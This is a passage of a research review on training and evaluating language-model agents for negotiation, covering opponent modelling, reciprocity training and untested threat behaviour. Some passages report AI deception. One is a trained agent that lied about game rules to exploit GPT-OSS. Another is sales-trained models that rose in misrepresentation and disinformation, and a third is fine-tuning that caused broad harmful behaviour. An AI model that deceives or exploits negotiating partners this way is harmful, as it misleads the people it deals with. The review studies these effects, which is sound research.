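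Li and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for the fair agent's success, that it could work out whom it was facing because its training mixture covered many different policies. But the cooperative and fair agents also had a different objective from the others. They searched for outcomes with a large product of both players' points, whereas the second competitive agent's search considered only its own points. An agent that searches for outcomes good for both players will usually raise the joint score, whether or not it can work out whom it is facing. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to run the fair agent again with its updating switched off.

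The deal rate also looks better than it should because it leaves out games that hit a two-minute time limit. Both players could gain in every game, and among the games that finished in time, people reached a deal in 96.2% of those with agents and 99.8% of those with one another. The time limit ended 15.2% of all games with agents and 6.3% of those between people. Counting these games as failures would lower the deal rates to about 82% and 94%. Some of the extra timeouts probably happened because the agents waited about ten seconds before each move, but others may have been disagreements that dragged on.

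### Knowing what the other side wants is not enough

In the lamp example, the customer's response follows directly from its beliefs, but a language model's response doesn't necessarily do so. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, delivery date, model, interior and warranty, and each side had randomly generated private preferences over them. They gave a ranked summary of the other side's preferences to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. The summary came with advice to demand something in return for every concession.

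The table gives each side's average score in completed deals, where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the side's ideal contract.

| Who knew the other's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Knowing the seller's preferences raised the buyer's score by 0.016, which could easily be chance. Knowing the buyer's preferences seems to have hurt the seller. Its score fell by 0.044, which could also be chance, while the buyer's rose by 0.069, which is unlikely to be chance. If failed negotiations count as 0, the seller's average falls from 0.388 to 0.314 and the buyer's hardly changes (0.566 and 0.561), so on this measure the information helped neither side.

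The informed models had taken in the summary of the other side's preferences. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract beliefs about the other side from the negotiators' written reasoning. They counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and the direction it preferred. Informed buyers' accuracy was above 0.7 halfway through the negotiation, and informed sellers took longer to reach that level. These scores partly measure reading, since the answers were in the prompt. But models without the summary also did better than chance, so they must have inferred some preferences from the conversation.

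Sellers had difficulty using this knowledge to their advantage. They tended to move their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, without getting much in return. When the two sides wanted different options for terms such as the model or interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not make up for it on price. The average price in those cases was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer gave way.

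The opening offer seems to have mattered more than either side's priorities. In 123 negotiations over one type of car, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and had little relation to how much the buyer or seller valued price. This evidence is weaker than the rest of the experiment because Cosentino and colleagues show the pattern in a plot without giving a figure for its strength, and they did not set the opening prices themselves. The result fits the cologne sale described earlier, in which the seller asked for much less after a very low opening offer.

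Cosentino and colleagues then tried to force the models to trade concessions by making each one write down, before every offer, something to concede and something to demand for it. When both sides were informed, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and brought the contracts no closer to the most efficient ones available. The two sides' plans often conflicted. In one negotiation, each side made a sensible proposal that didn't build on the other's. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 allowance on its old car, and the seller replied by offering to include accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

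DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results. Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016. Some of the sellers' generosity may come from the instructions, which told both sides that reaching a deal was important and urged them to converge as the negotiation went on. Both models date from 2025, and neither was trained for this task. The experiment still shows that an accurate description of the opponent is poor evidence of skill in dealing with it, but it doesn't establish that language models are unable to use what they know about an opponent.

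### Training inference and action together

*EpiAgent* (October 2026) describes an attempt to train the missing connection between a model's belief about its opponent and its next move. At each turn, a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, writes down a belief about its opponent, then chooses a move with that belief in view. In the bargaining version, the belief covers the opponent's target price, its limit, and whether its personality is patient (concedes slowly), urgent (wants a quick deal), or balanced (in between).

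Training uses self-play and switches between the two steps every ten rounds. The reward for a belief depends on how well it predicts the opponent's next message. Suppose the customer offers 50, believing the maker is in a hurry, and the maker replies that it could do 55 today. The model calculates how probable this reply would be if the belief were true, and a higher probability earns a higher reward. The method therefore never needs to tell the model the opponent's true personality. When training switches to moves, the reward comes mainly from the price.

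The researchers compared EpiAgent with four other agents built on the same model. One was trained through ordinary self-play with the same learning algorithm but had no separate belief step. The other three relied on prompting alone. ReAct reasons before it acts, Reflexion reviews its own decisions, and Hypothetical Minds writes and checks guesses about its opponent. Each of the five agents bargained with the other four and with a copy of itself over items from Craigslist, a classified advertisement site. An agent scored 1 for a price at its target and 0 for a price at its limit or no deal.

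| Agent | Average reward as buyer | Average reward as seller |
|---|---|---|
| EpiAgent | 0.092 | 0.321 |
| Ordinary self-play | 0.041 | 0.248 |
| Hypothetical Minds | −0.202 | 0.235 |
| Reflexion | −0.032 | 0.156 |
| ReAct | −0.142 | 0.202 |

The prompted buyers' averages are negative because they often paid more than their own limit, so part of EpiAgent's lead over them comes from learning to stay within a limit. An agent trained by ordinary self-play learns this too, so it is the better comparison. EpiAgent earned more than the self-play agent against all five opponents in both roles, although some of the gaps are no larger than the variation between repeated tests. The average lead is modest, about 2 for a buyer with a limit of 100 and a target of 60. EpiAgent did slightly better with the other agents than with its own copies, so self-play had not made it dependent on playing against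 itself.

Writing down a belief was not enough to produce this result. When the researchers kept the belief step but trained only the moves, the seller's average fell from 0.321 to 0.204, below the 0.248 of the agent with no belief step. This fits what Cosentino and colleagues found with untrained models.

While EpiAgent bargained with ReAct, the researchers also replaced its beliefs about its opponent's personality with either a random personality or the true one. As a buyer, EpiAgent earned 0.009 with the random personality, 0.160 with its own beliefs and 0.197 with the true personality, so its beliefs gave it about four-fifths of the benefit of knowing the truth. As a seller, it earned 0.406, 0.429 and 0.506 respectively, so its beliefs were hardly better than a random guess. Its advantage as a seller must come largely from something else, perhaps better moves that work against any personality.

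### When the opponent fits none of the types

With all these methods, if the true opponent is not on the agent's list, updating can only make the agent more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the customer's list contains only flexible and stubborn lamp-makers, but this one already has an offer of 90 from someone else. The lamp-maker refuses 50, the customer concludes that it is probably stubborn, and the lamp-maker then refuses 85 as well. A price of 95 would have benefited both, but no type on the customer's list would suggest offering it. Economists call a model like the customer's misspecified. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) uses the term for models that rule out either the true process that produces outcomes or strategies that others may actually use.

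Wrong types need not harm an agent if they are right about the moves on which its decision depends. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which an agent and another player choose left or right at the same time, and the agent finishes its task once their choices match. The other player alternates, starting with left. If the agent considers two types, one that always chooses right and one that repeats left, right, right, both are wrong about half the time. But both correctly predict right on the second move, so the agent succeeds by then. If its only type instead alternates starting with right, the agent makes the wrong choice every time, expects to succeed each time, and never finishes.

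The human experiment gives some reason for optimism. The fair agent's search assumed that its opponent was following one of the policies from training. No participant was, but the agent and its human partners still achieved a joint result close to that of two people. The cooperative agent made the same assumption, and the average product of the two players' points fell from 44.51 when it played copies of itself to 41.35 when it played people. Li and colleagues suspect that it had learned conventions that people did not share.

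EpiAgent's results don't address the objection, because every opponent in its tests used the same underlying model and had one of the three personalities listed in its prompt. It faced new methods of choosing moves but no new personality types. In the test with random beliefs, the buyer lost nearly all of its reward. An agent facing an unlisted type might do even worse, since a random guess among three personalities is right a third of the time.

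An opponent on the list can also hide its type. If flexible makers learn that this customer offers 85 after a refusal, they will refuse 50 every time and earn 45 instead of 10. The customer then learns almost nothing about the maker from a refusal. A customer that knew this would offer 60, but one that formed its estimates among honest makers will keep paying 85. A customer that never offered more than 60 would miss some deals with stubborn makers, but no maker could trick it into paying more. None of these experiments paired an adaptive agent with opponents trained to mislead it.

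Albrecht and colleagues propose two remedies for an incomplete list of opponent types. The agent can include a type that learns the opponent's behaviour without starting assumptions, or it can run a statistical test during the interaction to check whether its favoured type fits. Both need observations, and a negotiation may end after five or ten turns. Repeated negotiations with the same opponent would provide more, but according to *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), most work on improving language models' bargaining trains one policy for a single negotiation. A long relationship also gives a flexible maker more reason to pretend to be inflexible, because a few early refusals can earn it a higher price in every later sale.

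## How rewards and training partners shape bargaining dispositions

Suppose the lamp-maker supplies the same shop every month. Driving a hard bargain brings in a little more money now, but the shop can respond next month. Whether a trained agent learns to protect the relationship depends on whose payoff its training rewards and on how its training partners respond to greed. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) varied both and compared the resulting agents.

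### Three games about sharing

Each game has two players and lasts ten rounds, and the players see what happened in each round before the next begins. The first game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Piche and colleagues left out the game's name and called the moves A and B, so that a model could not simply rely on text about the dilemma in its training data.

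In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each player values each kind of item at either 1 or 10 apiece, and both can see all the values. The players always value at least one kind differently. They claim items at the same time. If their claims for one kind exceed the number available, the game divides those items in proportion to the claims.

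The third game, Trust-and-Split, divides ten coins by the same rule but hides the values. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message before they make their claims, and they need these messages to find out who values the coins more.

If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the winner can take all ten coins, worth 100 points. If the loser also claims all ten, each gets five, which gives the loser 5 points and leaves the winner with 50 instead of 100. Over many rounds each player has the losing hand about half the time, so two players who always let the winner take all the coins average 50 points each per round, while two who always claim everything average 27.5.

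No player can refuse a deal in the two sharing games, because the rule always divides the items. The players also have little reason to disagree about which division is best over the long run. These games therefore test greed and reciprocity, but not the choice between competing principles of fairness over which Stastny and colleagues' agents disagreed.

### Why self-interested training produced greed

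Piche and colleagues first trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by ordinary self-play, rewarding each copy for its own payoff. In all three games, every model ended up with the payoff that two greedy players would get. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models had started above that level, so training removed an existing cooperative tendency. The starting tendency is less clear in the sharing games, where the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy level before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play.

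This result follows from the learning method, which treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment and reinforces whatever earns more against that partner. In Trust-and-Split, claiming all the coins always earns at least as much in the current round as claiming fewer. Deferring earns more only if it leads the partner to defer later, which a partner that has not yet learned to reciprocate won't do. Both copies therefore learn to claim more, although each loses more from the other's larger claims than it gains from its own. A known last round can also undermine cooperation, but Piche and colleagues saw no difference when they varied the length of the game.

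Greed did not involve lying here. The agents told each other their hands truthfully and then each claimed all the coins.

The tendency changed when Piche and colleagues rewarded each copy for the sum of both payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, these agents averaged 49.9 with each other, almost the maximum, but when they met the greedy agents, they earned 17.5 while the greedy agents earned 50.6. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) describes the same trade-off in earlier research, where moral constraints can make language models more cooperative but also easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

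Rewarding agreement itself also makes models more inclined to agree. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) describes training in which pairs of personas negotiate answers to open-ended questions, and the model is penalised for what it said in negotiations that fail. The agreement rate rose from about 92% to 97%. This tendency is useful when the aim is a shared answer, but it might lead a model acting as a seller to accept a bad price.

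### Advantage Alignment, term by term

Advantage Alignment is a training method that some members of the same team had earlier helped to develop for small neural networks. It keeps the self-interested reward but changes how much credit each move gets. In the version that Piche and colleagues adapted for language models, the credit for an agent's move in round *t* is

*A*ₜ + *βγB*ₜ(*γA*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …)

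- *A*ₜ is the agent's advantage, which is how much more it earned from this round onwards than it did on average in other games with the same hands or item values. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses this term alone.
- *B*ₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round. It is positive if the partner came out better than usual.
- The bracket adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, so it is positive if the agent has been doing well.
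- *γ* is slightly below 1 and gives recent rounds more weight. *β* sets how much everything after the first term counts.

This formula strengthens moves that help the partner when the agent has been doing well, and moves that hurt the partner when the agent has been doing badly.

For Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues set *β* to 2 and *γ* to 0.96, and they divided payoffs by 100. Suppose the agent has the losing hand and defers, which lowers its own payoff by 5 points and raises its partner's by 50. If the partner deferred in the only earlier round and left the agent 50 points better off than usual, the credit for deferring is −0.05 + 2 × 0.96 × 0.5 × (0.96 × 0.5), or about 0.41, so training makes deferring more likely. If the partner was greedy and left the agent 50 points worse off than usual, the credit is about −0.51, so training makes deferring less likely. Ordinary reinforcement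 learning would give −0.05 in both cases.

Advantage Alignment assumes that the partner will tend to choose whatever gives it a higher payoff, so an agent that rewards good treatment gives its partner a selfish reason to treat it well. The method needs the partner's payoffs during training but not afterwards. LOLA, the method that Stastny and colleagues used, has a similar aim, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

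### How the trained agents did

Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this method eight times in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with a player that always cooperated. Against a player that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. The table gives average payoffs per round in the sharing games, with the first-named agent's payoff first.

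| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperative with cooperative | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Cooperative with greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

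In Split No-Comm, the greedy and cooperative players follow fixed rules, and the 127.5 figure can be derived from the rules of the game. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy player is an agent trained on its own payoff, and the cooperative player is an agent trained on the sum of the players' payoffs.

The Advantage Alignment agents lost only a little to greedy players and took more than an even share from players that always cooperated. Their disposition is closer to reciprocity than to generosity, with some opportunism when a partner never retaliates. An untrained model instructed to play tit-for-tat behaved similarly in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the sharing games.

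The averages include failures, since two of the eight runs in each sharing game ended in greedy play. If the two greedy runs in Trust-and-Split scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. A developer who uses this method once can therefore end up with the greedy disposition it was meant to prevent.

Piche and colleagues then looked for weaknesses by training a new, purely self-interested Qwen agent against partners that could no longer learn. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the new agent began to exploit it, and the gap in their payoffs kept growing. In some conversations, the agent had scissors and GPT-OSS had rock, but the agent said that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS accepted this and spent its reasoning on arithmetic. A single run against GPT-5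 nano, also on low reasoning effort, had a similar result after about 150 steps.

When the frozen partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent could not exploit it and learned to cooperate. This is good evidence of robustness, because the learner had many chances to find a weakness. But the test used only one learning method, and another might find one.

Piche and colleagues tested each agent only in games it had trained on. They also tried the training method on another model, Olmo 3, but all three runs broke down into malformed text. Their results show which dispositions training produced within each game, but not whether an agent that learned reciprocity by dividing coins would also reciprocate when negotiating a lamp contract.

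### One partner, the latest copy or a store of earlier copies

The training partner made a large difference in these experiments. The same Qwen model, with the same self-interested reward in the same game, learned to be honest but greedy with copies of itself, to lie to GPT-OSS-120B, and to cooperate with a frozen Advantage Alignment agent.

We expect an agent trained with one fixed partner to learn whatever tactics work on that partner. A fixed partner cannot learn to resist a trick, so a trick that works once keeps earning reward. The lie about scissors fits this, and GPT-OSS would probably have stopped accepting it if it had been learning too. The very low opening offers of Liu and colleagues' buyer also fit, since its training seller responded to them by asking for less. Bergemann and colleagues also used a fixed partner, but their result is harder to interpret because a flaw in their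 reward made one model close bad deals. A fixed partner that retaliates can instead teach cooperation. Liu and colleagues showed that their buyer's demanding style still worked with other sellers, but Piche and colleagues did not check whether the agent that lied to GPT-OSS would lie to other partners.

An agent that trains with its latest copy no longer has a partner it can always exploit. However, in the sharing games both copies still ended up greedy, and in the lever game they still settled on arbitrary conventions. An agent can also become good at playing its most recent self while losing the ability to deal with earlier versions.

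Training against stored earlier copies of the agents should protect against this kind of forgetting. In Piche and colleagues' version, each practice game has a 50% chance of using a stored copy as the partner. To see what this contributed, they retrained the agents three times without one part of the method. The scores are average payoffs per round.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
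|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without stored copies | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| With stored copies, but without the partner term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Stored copies clearly helped in Split No-Comm, where all three runs without them became greedy. About a quarter of runs with the full method also failed, but at that rate, three failures in three runs would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. In the other two games, the stored copies made little difference. They also did not produce cooperation by themselves, since every run without the partner term in the formula became greedy in every game.

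The earlier versions of an agent that is becoming greedy don't offer much variety as training partners. They may demand a little less than the current version, but none of them has learned to reciprocate. A population of separately trained agents, such as the one Li and colleagues combined with search, can include partners that the learner would never have become. Whether training with them makes the learner more cooperative depends on how they behave and what the reward favours.

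### From one game to another

A language model has read a great deal about how generous and ruthless people behave in many situations, so rewarding ruthless moves in one game might bring out a ruthless character everywhere. Alternatively, training might attach a new response to one kind of prompt and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. Affonso notes that studies of a few similar games cannot distinguish a general disposition from a quirk of those games.

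In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) tested whether behaviour learned in the prisoner's dilemma carried over to a simple bargaining game. They used supervised fine-tuning to train two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples of a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The answers in the first set maximised the player's own expected payoff, while those in the second gave equal weight to that payoff and to what the player would earn if the opponent followed the same strategy. The second rule is a version of Kant's idea that people should act as they would want everyone to act.

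Neither set included the ultimatum game. In Lu and colleagues' version, the proposer offers either an even split of 100 points or a particular uneven one, and a rejection leaves each player with 10 points. The table shows how often each kind of responder accepted the uneven split. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with 112 participants.

| Points offered to the responder | People | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested version | Moral version |
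|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 35 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 30 | 96% | 100% | 96% | 66% |
| 25 | 90% | 100% | 24% | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 15 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

Training in one game clearly changed behaviour in another, but not as intended. A responder that cares only about its own points should accept 15, because rejecting leaves it with 10, but the self-interested version rejected that offer every time. Lu and colleagues link its acceptance rate to its beliefs about the other player, but those beliefs should not matter once the offer has been made. According to their account of the moral rule, a player who follows it would also accept any offer. Both versions became more willing than people to give up points to reject an uneven split.

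In the trust game, one player can hand over money, which then grows, and the other can share the larger sum or keep it all. Before training, GPT-4o shared in 95% of cases, compared with 33% for people. After training, the self-interested version shared in 55% and the moral version in 88%. Self-interest did carry over here, but only partly, since keeping the money always pays more and a fully self-interested player would never share.

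Some of the transfer looks like a habit of giving the same answer. The self-interested version cooperated every time it moved first in the prisoner's dilemma, even when its own beliefs favoured defecting. In one version of the game, those beliefs implied an average of 27.5 points for cooperating and 50.3 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suggest that this came from their choice of training examples, many of which had cooperation as the best first move. The same model made the cooperative first move every time in the other two games. When it moved second in the prisoner's dilemma, the correct training answer was always 0, which meant defection. For the second mover in the ultimatum game, 0 means rejection. A habit of answering 0 may have contributed to the model's rejections, but it can't fully explain them, because the model accepted the more generous offers.

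Evidence from other game experiments is also mixed. *MoralReason* (2025) discusses work by Tennant and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with explicit moral rewards, based partly on an action's consequences and partly on whether it broke a rule. The moral behaviour carried over to similar games, but *MoralReason* argues that the training and test games were too alike to prove that the model had learned something general. This objection is weaker for Lu and colleagues' ultimatum results, because accepting an offer is a different decision from cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. In that study, however, the behaviour that appeared in the new game was not the one the researchers had tried to teach.

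Practice can also make an agent worse at a later game. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had language models play a series of progressively more complex games. In a later game, where players could contribute to a common fund and punish one another, the models' payoffs were 27.4% lower than without this practice.

### Effects on conduct outside bargaining

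Lu and colleagues also found that training on numerical examples of a prisoner's dilemma changed their models' answers to a question about self-driving cars. They asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing it would be to buy a car programmed to save as many lives as possible, even if that meant sacrificing its passengers. The self-interested version averaged 87.5 when the other passenger was a coworker and 20 when it was a family member. The untrained model averaged 71 and 66 in the same two cases, and the moral version averaged 67 and 66.

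Lu and colleagues interpret this as self-interest that depends on the personal stakes. If so, the model should want to buy a car that protects its passengers, but it rated its willingness to buy one at 0 when a family member was on board. Training changed the model's behaviour well beyond the original game but did not make it consistently selfish.

Lu and colleagues' price-setting experiment is also hard to reconcile with such a character. Two models repeatedly set prices for rival products. If each did the best it could against the other in a single round, both would charge 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.93. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, pairs of untrained models charged the most, close to the monopoly price. Pairs of self-interested models charged less, and pairs of moral models charged the least, though still more than 1.47. Training for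 self-interest made the models less inclined to keep prices high together. The researchers ran only three simulations per pairing and instruction, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

Training a model to win customers could also affect its honesty. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning message, and a second also taught it to predict the audience's comments. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o judged whether the messages were harmful. The table gives the percentage it flagged before training and after training with the second method.

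| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou conclude that as models get better at competing, their conduct gets worse. The largest rise, a near tripling of Qwen's disinformation on social media, supports this. The evidence from sales, the task closest to bargaining, is much weaker, because an increase from 0.91% to 1.27% is only about four more misleading pitches in 1,024 and could easily be chance. The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise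 in deceptive marketing that El and Zou's abstract reports together come from different training methods. For Llama, the method that raised deception by 14.0% raised its share of customers' choices by 5.9 percentage points over an even split. The gain in persuasiveness was not limited to simulated customers, since people in a separate test chose that model's pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

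These tests used new items but the same kind of task. They show that training for one goal can also teach a model an unwanted habit, but not that a model trained to sell would deceive people in other work. The audience also chose only between finished messages and could not ask questions. One trained model advertised a smartwatch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. That claim might have been less profitable if a customer could have asked about the material.

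El and Zou describe stronger evidence for a broad change of character from Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on narrow sets of unsafe examples and found that they then behaved harmfully or deceptively outside the area they were trained on. But unsafe examples are much clearer signs of bad character than a demand for ten coins. A model could easily learn greedy claims as a normal way to play a game, so training on self-interested bargaining might have a much weaker effect.

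In *Pedagogical Games* (2026), researchers used explicit moral rewards to fine-tune language models on purely numerical games with no moral language. The training reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. The models could not simply have been responding to the wording of the training prompt, because the new environments contained nothing like it.

The effect appeared after training on repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, but not after training on games in which two players reward or punish each other's moves. The game's difficulty also had to suit the model's ability. Narrow training can therefore have broad effects, but learning a disposition well in one game does not guarantee that it will spread to other situations.

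All three of Piche and colleagues' games have two players, and reciprocity sustains cooperation in each. If the pattern in *Pedagogical Games* also holds for self-interested rewards, greed or reciprocity learned in such games would have little effect on a model's conduct elsewhere. Lu and colleagues' results count against this, since examples from a two-player game changed their model's answers about cars. The two studies used different models, rewards and training methods, and neither trained a model on negotiations with offers and counteroffers. They therefore leave open how much bargaining practice would change a model's general conduct.

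## Behaviour that training never reaches: refusals, threats and commitments

An agent can practise thousands of sales without ever receiving an insulting offer or having to decide whether to carry out a threat. Its training results may therefore reveal little about how it behaves when bargaining goes badly. This argument has two premises: reward shapes behaviour only in the situations that training reaches, and successful bargaining makes refusals, carried-out threats and breakdowns rare. If both are true, even an agent with an excellent training record could do almost anything in those rare situations.

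### Two policies with the same reward

Suppose an agent is trained as the responder in an ultimatum game, where a proposer offers it a share of 100 and a rejection leaves both players with nothing. If no proposer in training offers less than 40, a policy that accepts every offer earns the same reward as one that rejects offers below 30. If a new proposer then offers 10, the first policy accepts, which gives the agent 10 and the proposer 90, while the second rejects and both get nothing.

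A few low offers in training may not change this. If one offer in a thousand is 10, the two policies' average rewards differ by 10/1,000, or 0.01. Suppose the other offers are spread evenly between 40 and 60. Over 30,720 games, the number in Liu and colleagues' training run, chance would typically move the average by about 0.03, so the average would not reliably show which policy is better.

Learning algorithms can do better than this by comparing different responses to the same offer. A run of that length would include about 31 offers of 10, and an agent that accepted half of them would soon have evidence that accepting pays more. But an agent that already rejects such offers 99% of the time has about a 73% chance of never accepting one, in which case it would have nothing to compare with rejection. To learn that a different response is better, an agent has to encounter the situation in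 training and also try that response there.

If an agent rejects every offer below 30, proposers earn nothing from such offers and learn to stop making them. When the threat of refusal works better, the agent carries it out less often, so training has fewer chances to change how it responds to low offers.

The second premise is weaker for ordinary refusals. Liu and colleagues' buyer, for example, experienced many breakdowns over price, both during its early deadlock and afterwards. But neither side could harm the other except by failing to agree, so the buyer learned nothing about carrying out a more destructive threat.

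### Subgame perfection

Game theorists have a standard that separates the two policies. *Ultimatum game* (2023) explains it with a version of the game that has only two possible offers, say 50 and 10. This version has two equilibria in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In one, the responder would accept either offer, so the proposer offers 10. In the other, the responder would accept only 50, so the proposer offers 50. This second responder would gain nothing by also accepting 10, because the proposer never offers it.

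Subgame perfection is stricter, requiring a strategy to be best at every point in the game, including points that play does not reach. Once the proposer has offered 10, the responder loses 10 by rejecting it, so only the first equilibrium meets this requirement. The second depends on a threat that the responder would have no reason to carry out.

*Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) notes that ordinary equilibrium allows arbitrary behaviour at points that play does not reach. This can hurt a player whose opponents make mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem because its rewards come only from games that the agents play. Self-play does not necessarily solve it. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), repeatedly training each player to do its best against the other's latest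 policy can fail even in games where the players can see everything, though in those games it is guaranteed to work if each best response is also subgame-perfect.

An agent can profit by failing to meet this standard. In the two-offer game, a responder that would refuse 10 earns 50, while one that would accept it earns 10. Being disposed to refuse therefore helps an agent when the proposer knows about it and gives way, but it destroys value when the proposer doesn't know and makes a low offer.

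*Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) describes a way to rule out such threats that the economist Reinhard Selten suggested. Selten assumed that each player makes every possible move with at least some small probability, so that play reaches every part of the game, and then let that probability shrink towards zero. If a proposer offers 10 by mistake once in a million games, planning to refuse that offer earns slightly less on average than planning to accept it, so a perfectly rational responder would accept. The difference in average reward would be only 0.00001, which is far too small for a learning algorithm to detect.

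### How often low offers would have to occur

Agents in training often try moves at random, so they reach some rare situations. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) studied whether this is enough in a simple model of learning in the ultimatum game. Large populations of proposers and responders divide 40 units. Each proposer makes a fixed offer from 1 to 40, each responder has a minimum it will accept, and strategies that earn more than average become more common. Subgame perfection predicts an offer of 1, but when every strategy started out equally common, the usual offer settled at 9.

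Gale and colleagues then had a fixed share of each population pick up strategies at random, as if they had learned them for some other game. There were therefore always some proposers making low offers, and responders who refused them gave up the amount offered. When the share was the same for proposers and responders, the usual offer settled at 7, whether the share was one in ten or one in 10,000. The offer fell to 2 or 3 when the proposers' share was ten times the responders', and to 1 only when it was at least a hundred times as large.

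Rare low offers push responders towards accepting, but this push must be stronger than the random changes in responders' behaviour. Gale and colleagues expect those changes to be larger among responders than among proposers, because a responder loses little by refusing a small offer. The responders in the model also continued to differ in which offers they would accept. When the usual offer was 9, many would have accepted less, but rejections were so rare that an observer could not have told the lenient responders from the strict ones.

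These numbers don't apply directly to neural networks, but the comparison between a weak reward and other influences does. A designer who wants training to cover low offers can include them deliberately. For example, the software that set the buyers' opening offers in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* could just as easily have set some at 2% of the list price.

Some algorithms also learn more from rare situations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one, counterfactual regret minimisation, best known from poker. It weights each decision by how likely the opponent's moves are to lead to it and ignores how likely the agent's own moves are to do so. An agent that rarely makes threats could therefore still learn what to do after making one. This doesn't help the responder in the ultimatum game, because the proposer decides whether to make a low offer.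 If no proposer ever offers 10, the responder's decision about that offer still has a weight of zero.

### Spillover from nearby situations

Training a neural network on some offers also changes how it responds to offers it never encountered, because it doesn't store a separate response to each one. Training it to accept 40 changes how it responds to 39 and probably how it responds to 10. An agent trained only on offers worth accepting may learn to accept everything, while a seller that has profited from turning down opening offers may learn to refuse.

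In Lu and colleagues' experiment, training GPT-4o on a self-interested version of the prisoner's dilemma made it reject low offers in the ultimatum game, even though it would have earned more by accepting them. The training contained no ultimatum offers, so no reward or example corrected this response.

It is more accurate to say that training can change behaviour in any situation but checks the results only in the situations it reaches. Behaviour in other situations is therefore less arbitrary than the original argument suggests, but not necessarily safer.

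### How language models respond to low offers

Language models also have a source of behaviour for these situations in the human writing they learned from. People in many different societies reject some unfair offers, so we might hope to find similar behaviour in that writing. Gale and colleagues suggest that people bring habits to the laboratory from everyday bargaining, where the two sides usually have more equal power. According to *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), earlier experiments found that people are more likely to reject offers lower than those they would make, and that people who offer more also say they would demand more. We could therefore make a reasonable guess about a person's refusals from their offers alone.

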